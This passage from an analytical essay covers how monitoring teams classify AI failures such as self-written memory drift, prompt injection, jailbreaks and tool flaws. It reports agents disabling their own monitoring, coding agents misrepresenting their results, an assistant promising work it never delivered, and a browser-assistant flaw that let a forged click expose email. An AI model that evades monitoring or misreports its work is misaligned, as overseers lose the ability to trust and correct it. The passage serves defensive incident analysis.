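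Das and colleagues compared each agent with a copy that had no revisions, so they showed that revising caused extra failures but not which saved item caused them. They point out that identifying the item would require a comparison with an agent that differed only in that item. The travel company can make this comparison with the removal test, which involves deleting one note, keeping the rest, and running the task again.

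These notes are closer to drift that continues from one session to the next than to prompt injection, because nobody sought the result and the agent changed through ordinary work with one user. Taken literally, the definition of prompt injection also covers them, since a model's own earlier words have no authority and the agent treated them as instructions. But there would be no outside text to find and no sender to block. The remedy is to delete the notes and limit what the agent may write into its own instructions.

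### Behaviour that fits none of the three

Some off-policy behaviour involves no attacker, no planted text and no gradual drift over a long conversation. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that some of the company's agents read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safeguards. The people who gave those instructions were authorised to do so and presumably did not want that result, so calling it a jailbreak or an injection would misdirect the investigation.

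Behaviour of this kind is uncommon but not negligible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented what it had achieved, for example by claiming approval it did not have. Severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common.

Chat assistants can also mislead users without any attack. In one conversation that OpenAI flagged, a user waited hours for work the assistant had promised but never delivered, which broke the company's rule on honesty. The long wait does not make this a case of drift, because the assistant might have made the same empty promise in its first reply. Testing the same request in a fresh conversation could help settle whether it would have.

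A reviewer who meets a doubtful case should record the rule the model broke and what it was trying to do at the time. There is no agreed format for this record. CTech quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing and use.

### Labels with probabilities

An obvious objection to this procedure is that the difference between a jailbreak and an innocent conversation depends on intent, which nobody can observe. OpenAI researchers have partly accepted this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical information about fireworks. An older model, o3, answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The researchers concluded that training a model to guess the user's motive makes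 its behaviour brittle.

GPT-5's training based the reward mainly on the reply. Each reply received a reward of *h* × *s*, where *h* measured how helpful it was and *s* how well it followed the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. An unsafe reply received nothing, however helpful it was, and a safe but useless one received little. The model still refuses when a user openly states a harmful aim.

This is a good way to decide what a model should write, but it does not settle whether a monitoring team should close an account. Yuan and colleagues still sorted requests into benign, dual-use and malicious when they reported their results. They admit that these labels are fairly subjective and that their classifier tended to mark some ambiguous requests as malicious.

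An uncertain label can still be useful if it includes the degree of uncertainty. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that safety classifiers did better when they learned to identify the user's likely intent before deciding whether a request was harmful. Estimates of intent can therefore be informative, but a classifier that does well on a test may still be wrong about a particular person.

The odds that a user is an attacker equal the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by how many times more common that evidence is among attackers than among innocent users. If 1 in 50 people who have the conversation about changing bookings is an attacker, the odds are 1 to 49. Because the two customers sent identical messages, each still has a 2% chance of being an attacker after we read the transcript.

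Now suppose one account also has three other sessions asking for the missing details, a pattern 20 times as common among attackers as among other users. The odds rise to 20 to 49, or 29%. If that user also changed his story after a refusal, which is 10 times as common among attackers, the odds become 200 to 49, or 80%. The last step assumes that the two habits are independent, but someone who splits a task between sessions may also be more likely to invent new stories, so 80% is probably too high. A team would also have to estimate these ratios from past cases, some of which it will have labelled wrongly.

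Sometimes the evidence will leave the team in doubt. In another conversation that OpenAI flagged, a user who seemed distressed wanted help rewriting a message that asked someone for a gift card. The assistant had earlier advised against asking for money, but then wrote a polished request. The user may have been desperate or running a romance scam. An honest record would include both possibilities and the evidence that would distinguish them, such as whether the same account had sent similar messages to other people.

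### What a wrong label costs

| What happened | What the team recorded | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A customer pasted in a hidden instruction | Jailbreak | She loses her account, and the forum page catches someone else |
| A user slowly talked the assistant out of a rule | Benign drift | He gets an apology and another chance |
| The assistant drifted during a conversation about grief | Jailbreak | A vulnerable user loses support and may feel accused |
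| The application had a security flaw | Jailbreak or prompt injection | The flaw stays open |

The last mistake can affect the most people. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the security firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Clicking on certain built-in tasks started them, but the assistant never checked whether a person had clicked. Another browser extension could fake a click and get the assistant to read the user's email.

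In the record, a tool's faulty click might look as if the user had asked for something odd or the model had obeyed a planted instruction. Closing the user's account would punish a victim, and training the model to resist persuasion would not help, because nobody had persuaded it. The fix is to check the click. *CARE* tries to catch such cases by replaying a failure and changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. Without such tests, developers may train a model to work around a broken tool without fixing the tool.

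How sure the team needs to be before closing an account depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the user is an attacker, *C* the harm from closing an innocent customer's account, and *A* the harm from leaving an attacker's account open. Closing the account does less expected harm than leaving it open when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*A* + *C*). If closing an innocent customer's account is nine times as bad as leaving an attacker's open, the team needs to be more than 90% sure.

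The company can change *A* without learning more about the customer. If a refund tool that checks the fare reduces the damage an attacker can do by 90%, the threshold rises to about 99%. The team would then rarely have good reason to close an account over a suspicious rehearsal, and the real staff trainer could keep practising.
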